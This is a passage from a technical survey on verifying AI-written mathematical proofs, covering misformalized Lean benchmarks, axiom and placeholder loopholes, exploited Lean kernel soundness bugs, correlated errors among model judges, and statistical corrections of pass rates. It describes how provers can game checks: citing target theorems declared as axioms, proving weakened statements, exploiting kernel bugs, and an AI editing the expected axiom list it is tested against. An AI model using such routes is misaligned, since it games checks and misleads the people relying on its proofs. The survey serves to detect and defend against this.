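Even this weak check improved FaithSieve's final verdicts. On 350 Olympiad-style proofs, the full system with GPT-5.4 correctly classified 93.7% as valid or flawed. Disabling or loosening the check lowered this to 86.3%, below the 88.3% that GPT-5.4 achieved without Lean evidence.

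The improvement over GPT-5.4 alone came entirely from fewer false rejections, which fell from 33 to 14 of the 153 valid proofs. Each method accepted 8 of the 197 flawed proofs. On a second set of 200 university-level proofs, false rejections fell from 22 to 9 of 130, while false acceptances rose from 4 to 6 of 70. One would expect this pattern if drifted statements sometimes lent support to flawed steps, but the numbers are too small to establish that they did.

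### Misformalized statements in benchmarks

Benchmarks of formal problems contain the same kind of errors. Ammanamanchi and colleagues counted some of them by running automatic checkers on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks. Some checkers try to disprove a statement with specific numbers or to prove that its hypotheses contradict each other. Others warn about Lean's arithmetic conventions, such as 2 − 3 = 0 in the natural numbers.

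The checkers produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 came with a machine-checkable proof of a defect. Half of these, 199, were ProverBench entries that used axioms. The totals count some problems several times, because many of the versions are copies or corrections of one another.

| Collection | Statements | Misformalizations | How people found them |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F, seven versions | 244 to 488 each | 0 to 13 proven defects per version | Automatic checkers |
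| ProofNet, original | 371 | 5 proven defects | Automatic checkers, with a counterexample for each |
| ProofNet#, a corrected version | 371 | 1 proven defect | Automatic checker, with a counterexample |
| Formal Conjectures, whole collection | 7,559 | 291 corrected | Reviewers, test statements, AI provers and public comments |
| Formal Conjectures, random sample | 100 | At least 14 | Later corrections, with manual and AI-assisted checks |

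The counts for miniF2F and ProofNet are minimums, because a checker that looks for contradictions and counterexamples does not detect a statement that is true but weaker than the original problem. Human reviewers can find such errors but miss others. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) describes a detailed review that corrected incomplete problem descriptions and wrong or missing solutions. The automatic checkers still found eight proven defects in each of the two versions the review produced.

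In Formal Conjectures, 252 of the 291 corrected errors (87%) came from the translation into Lean. Of these, 140 were misrepresentations of the informal text (such as a missing hypothesis), 103 came from overlooking how Lean represents numbers or other objects, and 9 were syntax errors. Another 23 came from conventions the source left unstated, and 16 from errors in the source.

People review every contribution to the collection, and the repository includes 2,144 test statements, mostly simple facts that should hold if a definition is right. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof also regularly tries to prove and disprove the statements. An unexpectedly easy proof is often a sign that the statement is wrong.

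The 291 corrections amount to 3.8% of the collection's current size, while the audit of the random sample found errors in 14% of it (Wilson interval 8.5% to 22%). These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the sample came from an early version and left out open problems. Still, the gap suggests that many errors remain uncorrected until someone checks a sample systematically. The error rate for research problems could be higher than 14%, since half of the sample was textbook results and simple supporting statements.

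Eleven of the 14 errors would not lead to a false acceptance. Seven of these changed the meaning slightly but left a problem at least as hard, and four made the statement unprovable. The other three errors weakened the claim, so 3% of the statements (exact interval 0.6% to 8.5%) could let a system succeed without solving the real problem.

Errors in benchmark statements affect scores in both directions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that had been unprovable. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. The researchers also found lower pass rates on ProofNet#, which repairs statements that were too weak, than on the original ProofNet.

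Language models can help find errors but raise many false alarms. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were right, so experts would have to read about four warnings for each real error. FaithSieve's check was too lenient instead, so a team can't know whether a fidelity check is strict or lenient without testing it.

### When a system proves the wrong problem

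AlphaProof exposed one such error in an internal draft of the Lean statement of Erdős problem 918. The problem is whether there is a graph with ℵ₂ vertices that needs ℵ₂ colours, although every subgraph on ℵ₁ vertices needs at most ℵ₀. Here ℵ₀, ℵ₁ and ℵ₂ are increasing sizes of infinity, starting with the size of the set of whole numbers. A colouring must give different colours to vertices joined by an edge. The draft followed a source that omitted "at most", so it required every such subgraph to need exactly ℵ₀ colours.

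AlphaProof found a trivial solution to the draft, and a short argument shows why one exists. If a graph with ℵ₁ vertices can be coloured with ℵ₀ colours, some colour must appear on ℵ₁ of the vertices. No two vertices of that colour are joined by an edge, so they form a subgraph that needs only one colour, and the draft's condition fails. The argument is correct, but it does not solve the real problem.

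Researchers can also disagree about whether a system proved the intended statement. Boris Alexeev used an AI system called Aristotle to prove a Lean version of Erdős problem 124. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say Aristotle exploited a weaker formulation than Erdős intended. *Formal Conjectures* says the statement had an unintended extra hypothesis, but the proof didn't rely on it. The two accounts may concern different flaws, since a proof that doesn't use the extra hypothesis can still establish too weak a conclusion.

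One safeguard is to have people write and review the formal statement before anyone has a proof, so that they can't adjust it to fit what a system managed to prove. For example, a formal proof confirmed an announced counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture using a statement already in the collection. Simpler subject matter also helps. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark that accepts only formal proofs, uses conjectures about integer sequences partly to reduce the risk of mistranslation.

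### Axioms and placeholders

Lean lets users leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry", which makes Lean treat the missing part as an axiom. They can also declare new axioms themselves. Either way, a file can compile without proving its main theorem. If a file declares the target theorem as an axiom, as many ProverBench entries did, a prover can pass the check by citing that axiom.

Software can detect this, so no expert panel is needed. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, including those used by earlier lemmas. Formal Conjectures accepts a proof only if the list contains nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. This rule also excludes proofs that use `native_decide`, a command that runs compiled code and accepts the result. The axiom list for the proof in Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) contains a fourth axiom created by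 `native_decide`, so anyone who accepts the proof must trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

An audit of a theorem's axioms can miss an unproved premise. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a large Lean project whose build stops if a main theorem's list of axioms changes. At one stage, the team turned an unproved premise into an explicit hypothesis of the theorem. The premise didn't appear in the list, because a hypothesis isn't an axiom, but the theorem was now conditional on it. Someone has to read the theorem's statement to notice this.

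The expected list also needs protection. A later change to the same project loosened the list while a supporting lemma was unfinished, and another audit caught this 14 minutes later. An AI that can edit both the proof and the test could make the same change, so the list should be kept where the AI can't edit it.

In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug in the `apply?` command could make a proof appear complete when the kernel had not checked it properly. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that this bug affected at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, one in miniF2F and two in PutnamBench.

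On Lean's forum, Rute (2025) argued that a checker shouldn't rely on Lean's ordinary axiom listing, because that code can have bugs too. He also proposed comparing each submitted theorem with a trusted copy of the statement, so that a prover can't change the problem undetected. Lean's developers have since released comparator, a tool for checking untrusted proofs.

### Kernel bugs and independent checkers

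A soundness bug lets the kernel accept a proof of a false statement. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that nobody found one in the Lean 3 kernel during its entire release history. The paper introduces an independent checker for Lean 4, written in Lean. Carneiro later reported that work on the checker had exposed one soundness bug, which has since been fixed.

Several more came to light in 2026, some with the help of AI. Patrick Hulin found one with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's language reference (2026) dates the fix to 22 July. Exploiting the bug required malicious code running in the same process as the kernel, so it didn't affect comparator.

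The next bug was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour, according to the account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The exploit also worked against comparator.

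A second checker doesn't always catch a false proof. The independent kernel nanoda, written in Rust, didn't have the bug behind the false disproof, but Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that nanoda accepted the disproof anyway. Lean's developers explain that Kumar had combined that bug with an unrelated one in nanoda. In another case, the official kernel and nanoda both accepted a false proof because they mishandled certain types. The developers believe Lean4Lean's checker doesn't have that bug.

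Other proof assistants have had soundness bugs. The developers of Rocq, formerly called Coq, keep a public list of critical bugs in its releases. *Reimplementing Mizar in Rust* (2023) describes how rewriting the checker of Mizar, an older system, exposed four ways to prove a contradiction. Mizar's developers then fixed all four.

Independent checkers for Lean proofs are now easy to find. A Lean presentation from June 2026 lists several, including nanoda, lean4lean and nanobruijn, and the Lean Kernel Arena runs checkers on a shared set of tests that includes proofs they should reject. To use a checker, a team exports the finished proof in Lean's low-level format and runs the checker on it from the beginning. Using at least two checkers with different designs is safer because they are less likely to share a bug.

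A measurement report should name the exact Lean version, the permitted axioms and every checker that accepted the proofs, because a false-acceptance rate is not a useful summary of the risk from kernel bugs. An author who isn't looking for a kernel bug is unlikely to hit one, but a prover that has found one can use it to prove anything. Rewarding an AI for every accepted proof also gives it a reason to search for such bugs. Years of reliable use by human mathematicians are therefore weak evidence that proofs from AI systems rewarded this way are correct.

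### True claims that fail

A formal pipeline can reject a true claim because it can't translate the claim, because a fidelity check rejects a good translation, or because it can't find a proof in time. Such failures can be common, as LeanSide's false-rejection rate of 27% shows.

A team can measure failures of proof search using statements known to be provable. In the random sample from Formal Conjectures, four of the 100 statements were unprovable as written. Claude Opus 5, working with Lean tools, proved 68 of the other 96 and failed on 28 (29%). Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a single attempt and no tools, proved about 22 and failed on 77%. These rates depend heavily on the time and tools allowed, so the team should fix both in advance and report them.

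Failing to find a proof is not evidence that a claim is false. FaithSieve treats a failed search as inconclusive and reports a refutation only after proving the claim's negation or finding a counterexample. A measurement should likewise count refuted and unresolved claims separately. But if users will see only accepted claims, the false-rejection rate should include valid claims left unresolved, because users won't see those either.

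## Verification chains that only check themselves

Checking whether a formal statement matches the original claim requires judgment, and many systems leave that judgment to a language model. A verification chain is closed if models make every judgment in it. Comparing its parts shows how often they agree, but not how often they are wrong. Measuring the error rate requires an external anchor, which is a source of truth outside the chain, such as a blind expert label or a planted error.

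### How a chain closes

The simplest closed chain is a model that grades its own proofs. The misunderstanding that led to an error can also lead the model to accept it. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

Developers often add a second model to grade the first one's reports. This catches objections the first model invented, but the second model can't catch flaws the first one missed unless it also checks the proof.

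Models can also write the marking rubric or the training labels. If a rubric leaves out a requirement, every judge that follows it may overlook the same mistake. Kong and colleagues used model-written labels for part of their verifier's training data. A model repaired flawed proofs by following experts' corrections, and strong models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 judged whether the repairs had worked. The team used the roughly 1,200 repaired proofs that passed as examples of valid proofs, so the verifier was trained to accept any flaws those models missed.

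A model that settles disputes between checkers, as GPT-5.5 did in Grayzel's study, has even less to review, because it never receives the claims that every checker accepted. Finally, a benchmark's creators may score it with their own verifier. The model being tested then gets credit for any flawed proof that the verifier accepts, and readers can't tell this from the scores.

### DeepSeekMath-V2

Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek trained a model to write and check proofs, using expert labels at some stages but not others. They collected 17,503 competition problems and had an earlier model write proofs. Experts gave each proof in a random sample a score of 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or omitted details, and 0 if it had a fatal flaw. The researchers then trained a verifier by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. The reward was 1 − |s′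 − s|, where s was the expert's score and s′ was the verifier's.

This reward depends only on the score, so a verifier could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while citing errors that don't exist. To prevent this, the team trained a meta-verifier, a model that checks whether the reported errors exist and justify the score. Experts scored the verifier's analyses to provide the meta-verifier's training data. The team then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score and used the improved verifier to reward the model that writes proofs.

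| What needed a judgment | Who or what judged it |
|---|---|
| First training proofs | Experts |
| First verifier's analyses | Experts |
| Later training proofs, before the last two rounds | Experts, helped by the verifier's lists of possible errors |
| Training proofs in the last two rounds | Verifier and meta-verifier |
| Improvement in the verifier's analyses | Meta-verifier |
| Proofs of 91 in-house problems and the 2024 Olympiad shortlist | Final verifier |
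| Proofs from three competitions and IMO-ProofBench | Experts |

In the last two rounds, the verifier analysed each new proof several times. When an analysis reported an error, the meta-verifier assessed that analysis several times, and a majority of those assessments had to confirm it. A proof received the lowest score that any analysis gave it, if enough of the analyses with that score were confirmed. If the meta-verifier confirmed no errors, the proof received full marks.

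The meta-verifier received only analyses that reported errors, so it could remove false objections but not add missing ones. Suppose 1,000 proofs are flawed. For 900 of them, each analysis has an independent 50% chance of finding the flaw, and for the other 100, no analysis can find it. Even with a perfect meta-verifier, about 104 flawed proofs would get full marks after eight analyses each, and 100 would after 64.

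Shao and colleagues say that quality checks showed good agreement between the automatic labels and expert judgment. They don't give the sample size, the agreement rate or the number of missed flaws.

The paper also reports that the average quality score of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held out from training. The meta-verifier assigned those scores, and its ratings had also been part of the verifier's reward. The analyses may well have improved, but the verifier may also have learned to produce analyses that the meta-verifier scores highly, whether or not they are better. Expert scores for some analyses from before and after the change would have separated the two explanations.

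The in-house comparison has a similar problem. DeepSeekMath-V2 outscored GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 91 problems, but it had been trained to score well with earlier versions of the verifier that graded all three models.

The competition results are much stronger evidence, because experts graded the proofs. They judged 20 of 24 problems fully solved. Shao and colleagues say that the proofs of those 20 passed all 64 of the system's checks, but they don't say whether any proof of the other four did too. If none did, all 20 acceptances were right, and the one-sided 95% upper bound on the false discovery rate is 14%.

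### Why agreement can't reveal the error rate

Suppose several models check 1,000 claims, and the system accepts a claim only if every model accepts it. In both of the following situations, the models unanimously accept 400 claims, disagree about 100 and unanimously reject 500. Suppose also, for simplicity, that every claim the system rejects is flawed.

| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 |
|---|---|---|
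| Unanimously accepted and valid | 400 | 340 |
| Unanimously accepted and flawed | 0 | 60 |
| Not unanimously accepted, all flawed | 600 | 600 |
| False discovery rate | 0% | 15% |
| False-acceptance rate | 0% | 9.1% |

No checker can detect the flaws in the 60 invalid proofs accepted in the second situation, so each checker gives these proofs the same verdict it would give valid ones. Replacing 60 valid accepted proofs with them therefore changes no verdict, and the agreement rate, kappa and every other statistic calculated from the verdicts stay the same.

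The same swap works for any number of the accepted claims. The verdicts are therefore consistent with any false discovery rate from 0% to 100%, which parallels Chen and colleagues' result for the base rate. Adding a meta-verifier or a model that settles disputes makes no difference if it can't detect the flaw either. The argument shows that the chain's own records can't rule out such flaws, but it doesn't prove that they exist.

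Disagreement between checkers is more informative than agreement because it puts a lower bound on their error rate. When two checkers give opposite verdicts on a claim, one must be wrong, so two checkers that disagree on 10% of claims have an average error rate of at least 5%. A chain's records can therefore show that its checkers are unreliable, but not that they are reliable.

### Testing independence on real votes

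The usual reply is that several independent reviews are very unlikely to all miss the same flaw. If eight reviews each miss a flaw independently with probability m, they all catch it with probability (1 − m)<sup>8</sup> and all miss it with probability m<sup>8</sup>. Expert labels show which of the reviewed proofs are flawed, so we can use them to test these predictions.

In the textbook-proof audit by Fang and colleagues, all eight reviews objected to about 60% of the flawed solutions, and none objected to about 7%. No single miss rate fits both figures:

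| | All eight reviews object | No review objects |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | 60.4% | 7.2% |
| Independent reviews, m = 6.1% | 60.4% | 0.00000002% |
| Independent reviews, m = 72% | 0.004% | 7.2% |

Independent reviews wouldn't fit the audit's results even if each review had its own miss rate. C is the share of flawed solutions that all eight reviews catch, and M is the share that all eight miss. If the reviews are independent, C<sup>1/8</sup> is the geometric mean of their catch rates and M<sup>1/8</sup> is the geometric mean of their miss rates. A geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary average, and the average catch rate and average miss rate add up to 1, so under independence C<sup>1/8</sup> + M<sup>1/8</sup> can be at most 1. In the audit, the sum is 0.94 + 0.72 = 1.66.

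Mistakes by the human graders can't explain the gap. Even if nine in ten of the "flawed" solutions that passed all eight reviews were really valid, the sum would be 1.49. But the audit's numbers may not be real results, so a second example is useful.

Requiring eight acceptances instead of one lowered the false-acceptance rate of Kong and colleagues' trained verifier from 23.0% to 15.0%. If its errors had been independent across reviews, the rate would have fallen to 0.0008%. The false-rejection rate rose from 18.6% to 20.6%, but independent errors would have raised it to 81%. Both kinds of error were therefore concentrated on certain proofs.

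This can happen even when no review influences another, because some flaws are harder to see. For example, Kong and colleagues' figures for flawed proofs would fit a verifier that always misses 15% of flaws and misses each of the others 9% of the time. Its false-acceptance rate would fall to 15.1% after three reviews, and the next five would barely change it. These numbers are rough because the test set was small.

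### Do different models make different mistakes?

Using several models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

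Kim and colleagues also used some of the models as judges, which marked an answer correct if it matched their own. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it gave credit for wrong answers it shared. It underestimated stronger models because it rejected their correct answers whenever its own answer was wrong.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied judges that choose the better of two responses. They calculated the correlation between judges' errors and divided the number of judges by the design effect to get an equivalent number of independent judges. The same adjustment is used for several proofs of one problem. The table gives their results on 400 pairs of responses.

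| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Majority-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three judges from different companies were the most accurate group, but their votes carried only about as much information as 1.4 independent votes. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between frontier models from different companies (0.42) was about the same as that between the three Gemini models (0.40).

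The correlation between frontier and open-weight models was much lower, at 0.07. But the mixed group's majority vote was less accurate than that of the three best judges, because many of the extra votes came from weak models. Low correlation alone is therefore a poor reason to choose a panel.

Using a different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested two decision models and found that their errors correlated with those of language models. The judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Some of this pattern may come from ambiguous grading conventions that every judge read literally, or from disagreement among the human raters.

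Models' errors can be highly correlated even when the models don't share a misunderstanding. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. The paper measures error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (0 or 1). When an unlikely event happens, even good forecasters all have large errors in the same direction, so much of this correlation could come from the events themselves.

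None of these experiments used proofs, so the correlations could be higher or lower for proof judges. Kong and colleagues provide weak evidence that proof judges overlook similar errors. Faulty reasoning and incomplete arguments accounted for 88% of the flawed proofs that GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted and 84% of those that Intern-S2-Preview-35B accepted. The two models missed the same kinds of errors, but these figures don't show whether they missed them in the same proofs.

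### Do models favour their own work?

Many studies have found that language models prefer their own output, but some of this preference arises because a model that answers a hard question wrongly will probably also struggle to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controlled for this by using models of similar ability as a baseline. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the measured self-preference fell by 99%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, 7 of the 11 models still showed a statistically significant preference for their own answers.

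*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that models favour their own wrong answers mainly on tasks where they answer poorly. Reasoning at length before giving a verdict reduced this bias.

A model that can't detect its own mistake will accept the flawed proof, even if it has no bias towards its own work. The cause matters less than the result to someone who relies on accepted proofs, but it does affect the remedy. Hiding the author's name or switching to an equally capable judge is unlikely to fix a lack of ability.

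### Chains with a partial anchor

Some studies check only part of what they measure against an external source. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, tested a system that rewrites a model's answer as a series of steps, has other models check them, and then certifies the answer or declines to. In three runs on 100 graduate-level science questions, the system certified 105 answers, of which 92 (87.6%) matched the answer key.

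The answer key can't show whether the reasoning was valid, so Gupta and colleagues gave the certified chains of steps to outside models without access to the key. One model audited all 105 chains and rejected 34. Of those 34, 25 had answers that matched the key. If the auditor was correct about all 25, almost a quarter of the certified chains reached the right answer by bad reasoning. But the auditor was given a shortened version of each chain, so it may have rejected some because context was missing.

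The key does allow a small test of the auditor. Of the 13 chains whose answers didn't match the key, the auditor rejected 9 and accepted 4. Assuming all 13 answers were wrong, its false-acceptance rate on these chains was 31% (exact interval 9% to 61%). A key can't show how often the auditor accepts chains with correct answers but faulty reasoning.

A second auditor finished only 57 of the chains. Its verdicts had a kappa of 0.573 with the first auditor's, and both accepted the same 32 chains. These figures imply that the auditors agreed on 46 chains and disagreed on 11, so at least 11 of their verdicts were wrong. Nobody knows how often they were both wrong about the other 46. Gupta and colleagues say that the audit has no human or formal check and that kappa measures consistency rather than accuracy.

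Kong and colleagues' meta-verifier agreed with experts 96.7% of the time. It is better grounded because it uses an expert's notes and doesn't have to find the error itself, so the high agreement isn't evidence that it could assess a judge without those notes.

ProverBench, Kong and colleagues' set of proof-writing problems, shows why the choice of labelled proofs matters. They scored models' proofs with a verifier they had trained, which had a false-acceptance rate of 15.0% on labelled proofs. If that rate held on ProverBench, a model that never wrote a valid proof would still score about 15%. But gpt-oss-120b scored 2.2% on the doctoral-level problems, so the verifier must have accepted far fewer than 15% of the model's flawed proofs on those problems.

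This is probably because the labelled proofs were selected to be hard to judge. The 15.0% figure therefore can't be used to correct the benchmark's scores. Having experts blindly grade a sample of each model's ProverBench proofs would provide a suitable error rate.

### What self-checking is good for

A filter can be useful even if nobody knows its error rate. In Gupta and colleagues' study, 56.3% of the model's first answers to the science questions matched the answer key, compared with 87.6% of the answers that the system certified. Someone would therefore have to read about 1.1 certified answers to find each correct one, instead of 1.8 first answers. However, the system certified an answer in only 35% of attempts.

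The same happened on a larger scale when Aletheia's verifier cut 700 answers to Erdős problems to 212. Most of the 212 were wrong, but the mathematicians had less than a third as many answers to read. A verifier's objections are also easier to check than a whole proof, because each one concerns a specific step.

Self-checking costs much less than expert review, but it can take more computation than writing the answer. Gupta and colleagues' step-by-step system used an average of 44,761 output tokens (units of text) per question, about eight times as many as a single answer. For comparison, they used the same number of tokens to generate eight answers per question and keep only those with enough agreement. Of the 35 answers this selected, 29 were right (82.9%). The step-by-step system was 4.8 percentage points more precise, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −8.2 to 18.5, so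 it may not be better than checking for agreement.

### Blind expert labels at the end

Experts should grade a random sample of what the finished chain accepts and rejects, without seeing its verdicts. This distinguishes the two situations described earlier. If 15% of the unanimously accepted claims are flawed, experts who catch every flaw have a 0.03% chance of finding none in a random sample of 50 of those claims. If the experts miss half of the flaws, the chance rises to 2%.

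Expert labels from the start of the chain are a poor substitute for new ones, because training changes the proofs that the verifier has to check. Suppose 50% of a model's proofs are valid, 45% have flaws the verifier can detect and 5% have flaws it can't. If training turns all the detectably flawed proofs into valid ones, the model has improved a great deal, and the verifier now accepts every proof. But its false-acceptance rate (the share of flawed proofs it accepts) has risen from 10% to 100%, because the only flaws left are ones it can't detect, and the early labels would not show this rise.

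### Planted errors

Planted errors take less work to use because the team already knows where they are. The team can also use them to test each part of a chain separately. For example, it could give a meta-verifier a flawed proof and a report that lists no errors. The meta-verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2's labelling process never received such reports.

The planted labels need checking too, because an edit meant to break a proof may not break it. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, although their verifier checks the output of scientific software, not proofs. They altered correct outputs in 800 ways that should make them wrong and 400 ways that should leave them equivalent. The verifier accepted 3 of the 800 and rejected 6 of the 400.

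Two people then reviewed 200 of these cases without seeing the intended labels. After settling their disagreements, they upheld 196 labels and overturned 4. Measured against the corrected labels, the verifier accepted 2 of 100 wrong outputs and rejected 2 of 100 correct ones. There were as many wrong labels as verifier errors, so unchecked labels could easily have distorted the result.

Li and colleagues tuned the verifier until it rejected all 28,808 wrong outputs in one test. After they stopped adjusting it, they also tested it on new alterations and found errors that the earlier test hadn't revealed. For example, the verifier rejected 6 of the 24 correct geometric outputs. A team that tunes a proof verifier on planted errors should likewise hold back some kinds of error for the final test.

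The main limit of planting errors is that people can plant only the kinds they think of. If a language model writes the errors, it may produce ones that similar models can detect. A low miss rate on planted errors is therefore only weak evidence that a chain has few blind spots, though a high miss rate is a clear sign of a problem.

### Another model family or a formal proof

Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that a judge from another company may add little independent evidence. Gupta and colleagues also tried judges from a different family in a cheaper version of their system. The share of certified answers that were right hardly changed, from 75.4% to 74.1%, but the share of attempts that ended in a certificate fell from 30.5% to 19.3%. A team can find out whether a new judge catches different errors by testing it on expert-labelled proofs, particularly flawed ones that the existing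 judges accepted.

Formal checking catches faulty reasoning more reliably, because a proof assistant's kernel doesn't share a language model's blind spots. But if a language model checks whether the formal statement matches the original claim, as in FaithSieve, that part of the chain still has no independent check.

Formal results can also help measure a prose judge's errors. If the kernel accepts a proof that a claim is false, and experts confirm that the formal statement matches the claim, then any prose proof of the claim is flawed and a judge that accepted it was wrong. Confirming the match takes experts much less time than checking whole proofs. This method covers only claims that someone has formalized and refuted, so the judge's error rate on them may be quite different from its rate on flawed proofs of true theorems.

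## Whether a measured error rate holds in later use

A team that has measured a verifier's error rates can use them to interpret its verdicts on claims that no expert has read. This works only if the verifier makes mistakes on the new claims as often as it did on the graded ones. The rates can change even if the verifier stays the same, because a new field, a new proof-writing model or a larger number of attempts changes the proofs it receives.

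### Correcting a pass rate

A judge's errors distort the share of a model's proofs that it accepts, but anyone who knows its error rates can correct for this. If π is the base rate, the share it accepts is

A = π × (1 − FRR) + (1 − π) × FAR.

Solving for π gives

π = (A − FAR) / (1 − FAR − FRR).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which W. J. Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of a screening test.

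Suppose experts grade a random sample of 200 from 1,000 claims and find 120 valid and 80 flawed. The verifier rejected 24 of the valid claims (20%) and accepted 8 of the flawed ones (10%). It accepted 52% of the 800 ungraded claims. The corrected base rate of valid claims among those 800 is (0.52 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 60%.

The interval has to allow for sampling error in all three inputs. A one-point error in A moves the estimate by 1 / (1 − FAR − FRR) points. A one-point error in FAR moves it by 1 − π times that amount, and a one-point error in FRR by π times that amount. Adding the three variances gives the standard error that Lee and colleagues use:

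√[A(1 − A)/n + (1 − π)² × FAR(1 − FAR)/n<sub>F</sub> + π² × FRR(1 − FRR)/n<sub>V</sub>] / (1 − FAR − FRR).

Here n is the number of ungraded claims, and n<sub>F</sub> and n<sub>V</sub> are the numbers of flawed and valid claims among those graded. In the example, the standard error is 4.5 points and the 95% interval is 51–69%. Lee and colleagues also adjust the counts for small samples, which hardly changes this interval. Running the verifier on millions more claims would narrow the interval only to 53–67%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 expert grades.

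The correction becomes unstable when Youden's index, J = 1 − FAR − FRR, is small. J is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts valid and flawed claims at the same rate. Llama 4 Maverick's error rates in *QEDBench* give a J of 0.23. With its acceptance rate of 90.2%, the corrected base rate is 68%, but it would be 58% if the false-acceptance rate were 80% instead of 74.8%.

The base rate is also hard to estimate when few claims are valid. If 5% of claims are valid, the verifier in the example accepts 13.5% of all claims. A team that had measured the verifier's false-acceptance rate as 14% instead of 10% would estimate the base rate at about −1%.

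The corrected estimate can also be less precise than one based on the expert grades alone. Its margin is ±8.7 points, compared with ±6.8 using only the 200 expert grades. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is more precise, assuming that the verifier can check unlimited claims. If the verifier's two error rates are equal, both must be below about 15%, and the base rate must not be too close to 0% or 100%. If both error rates are 10%, for example, the base rate must be between 17% and 83%.

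None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two answers, was accurate enough for the correction to need fewer human grades than a simple random sample. With GPT-5.2 Pro on *QEDBench*'s proofs, the correction would need about twice as many expert grades as a simple random sample for the same precision. The correction is therefore mainly useful when the expert grades come from an earlier study and nobody can grade the new claims.

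### Prediction-powered inference

If experts can grade some of the new claims, prediction-powered inference (PPI) usually makes better use of their time. It takes the share of ungraded claims that the verifier accepts and adds the difference between the experts' pass rate and the verifier's on the graded sample. For example, if the verifier accepts 52% of the ungraded claims and 55% of the graded ones, and the experts pass 62% of the graded ones, the estimated expert pass rate for the new claims is 52% + (62% − 55%) = 59%. PPI doesn't use the verifier's two error rates separately.

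A refinement called PPI++ starts from the experts' pass rate instead:

estimate = experts' pass rate + λ × (verifier's rate on ungraded claims − verifier's rate on graded claims).

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the verifier. The best value is lower for a less accurate verifier, so a poor verifier adds little noise. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for yes-or-no verdicts, a well-tuned PPI++ is as precise in large samples as any estimator can be. One estimator with this precision fills in the ungraded claims the same way the Begg–Greenes correction does.

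The table compares the methods for the example of 1,000 claims with 200 graded at random.

| Method | 95% margin for the base rate |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±8.7 points |
| Expert grades alone | ±6.8 points |
| PPI | ±6.4 points |
| PPI++ (λ = 0.54) | ±5.4 points |

The differences are larger with worse judges. Chen, Lu and colleagues tested the methods on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, using a random 10% of the human labels and two judges that often disagreed with people. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++, 35 to 44 for PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen.

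PPI's precision depends on having a graded sample from the same population. Suppose the team reuses its 200 grades for a new set of claims. Only 20% of the new claims are valid, and the verifier's error rates have not changed, so it accepts 24% of them. Rogan–Gladen gives the right answer, (0.24 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 20%. PPI adds the old eight-point difference and gives 32%, and PPI++ with the old λ gives 45%. Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan–Gladen for this reason, but it also gives wrong answers if the error rates change.

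### A new mix of claims

In *QEDBench*, experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, and 16.6% of the proofs that GPT-5.2 Pro accepted were flawed. GPT-5.2 Pro's false-rejection rate of 8.7% was calculated by subtraction, but the method appears sound because it reproduces the rate that the paper reports for DeepSeek-V3.

GPT-5.2 Pro accepted 38.0% of flawed proofs and rejected 8.7% of valid ones. If those rates held where only 20% of proofs were valid, it would correctly accept 18.3% of all proofs and wrongly accept 30.4%, so 62% of the proofs it accepted would be flawed.

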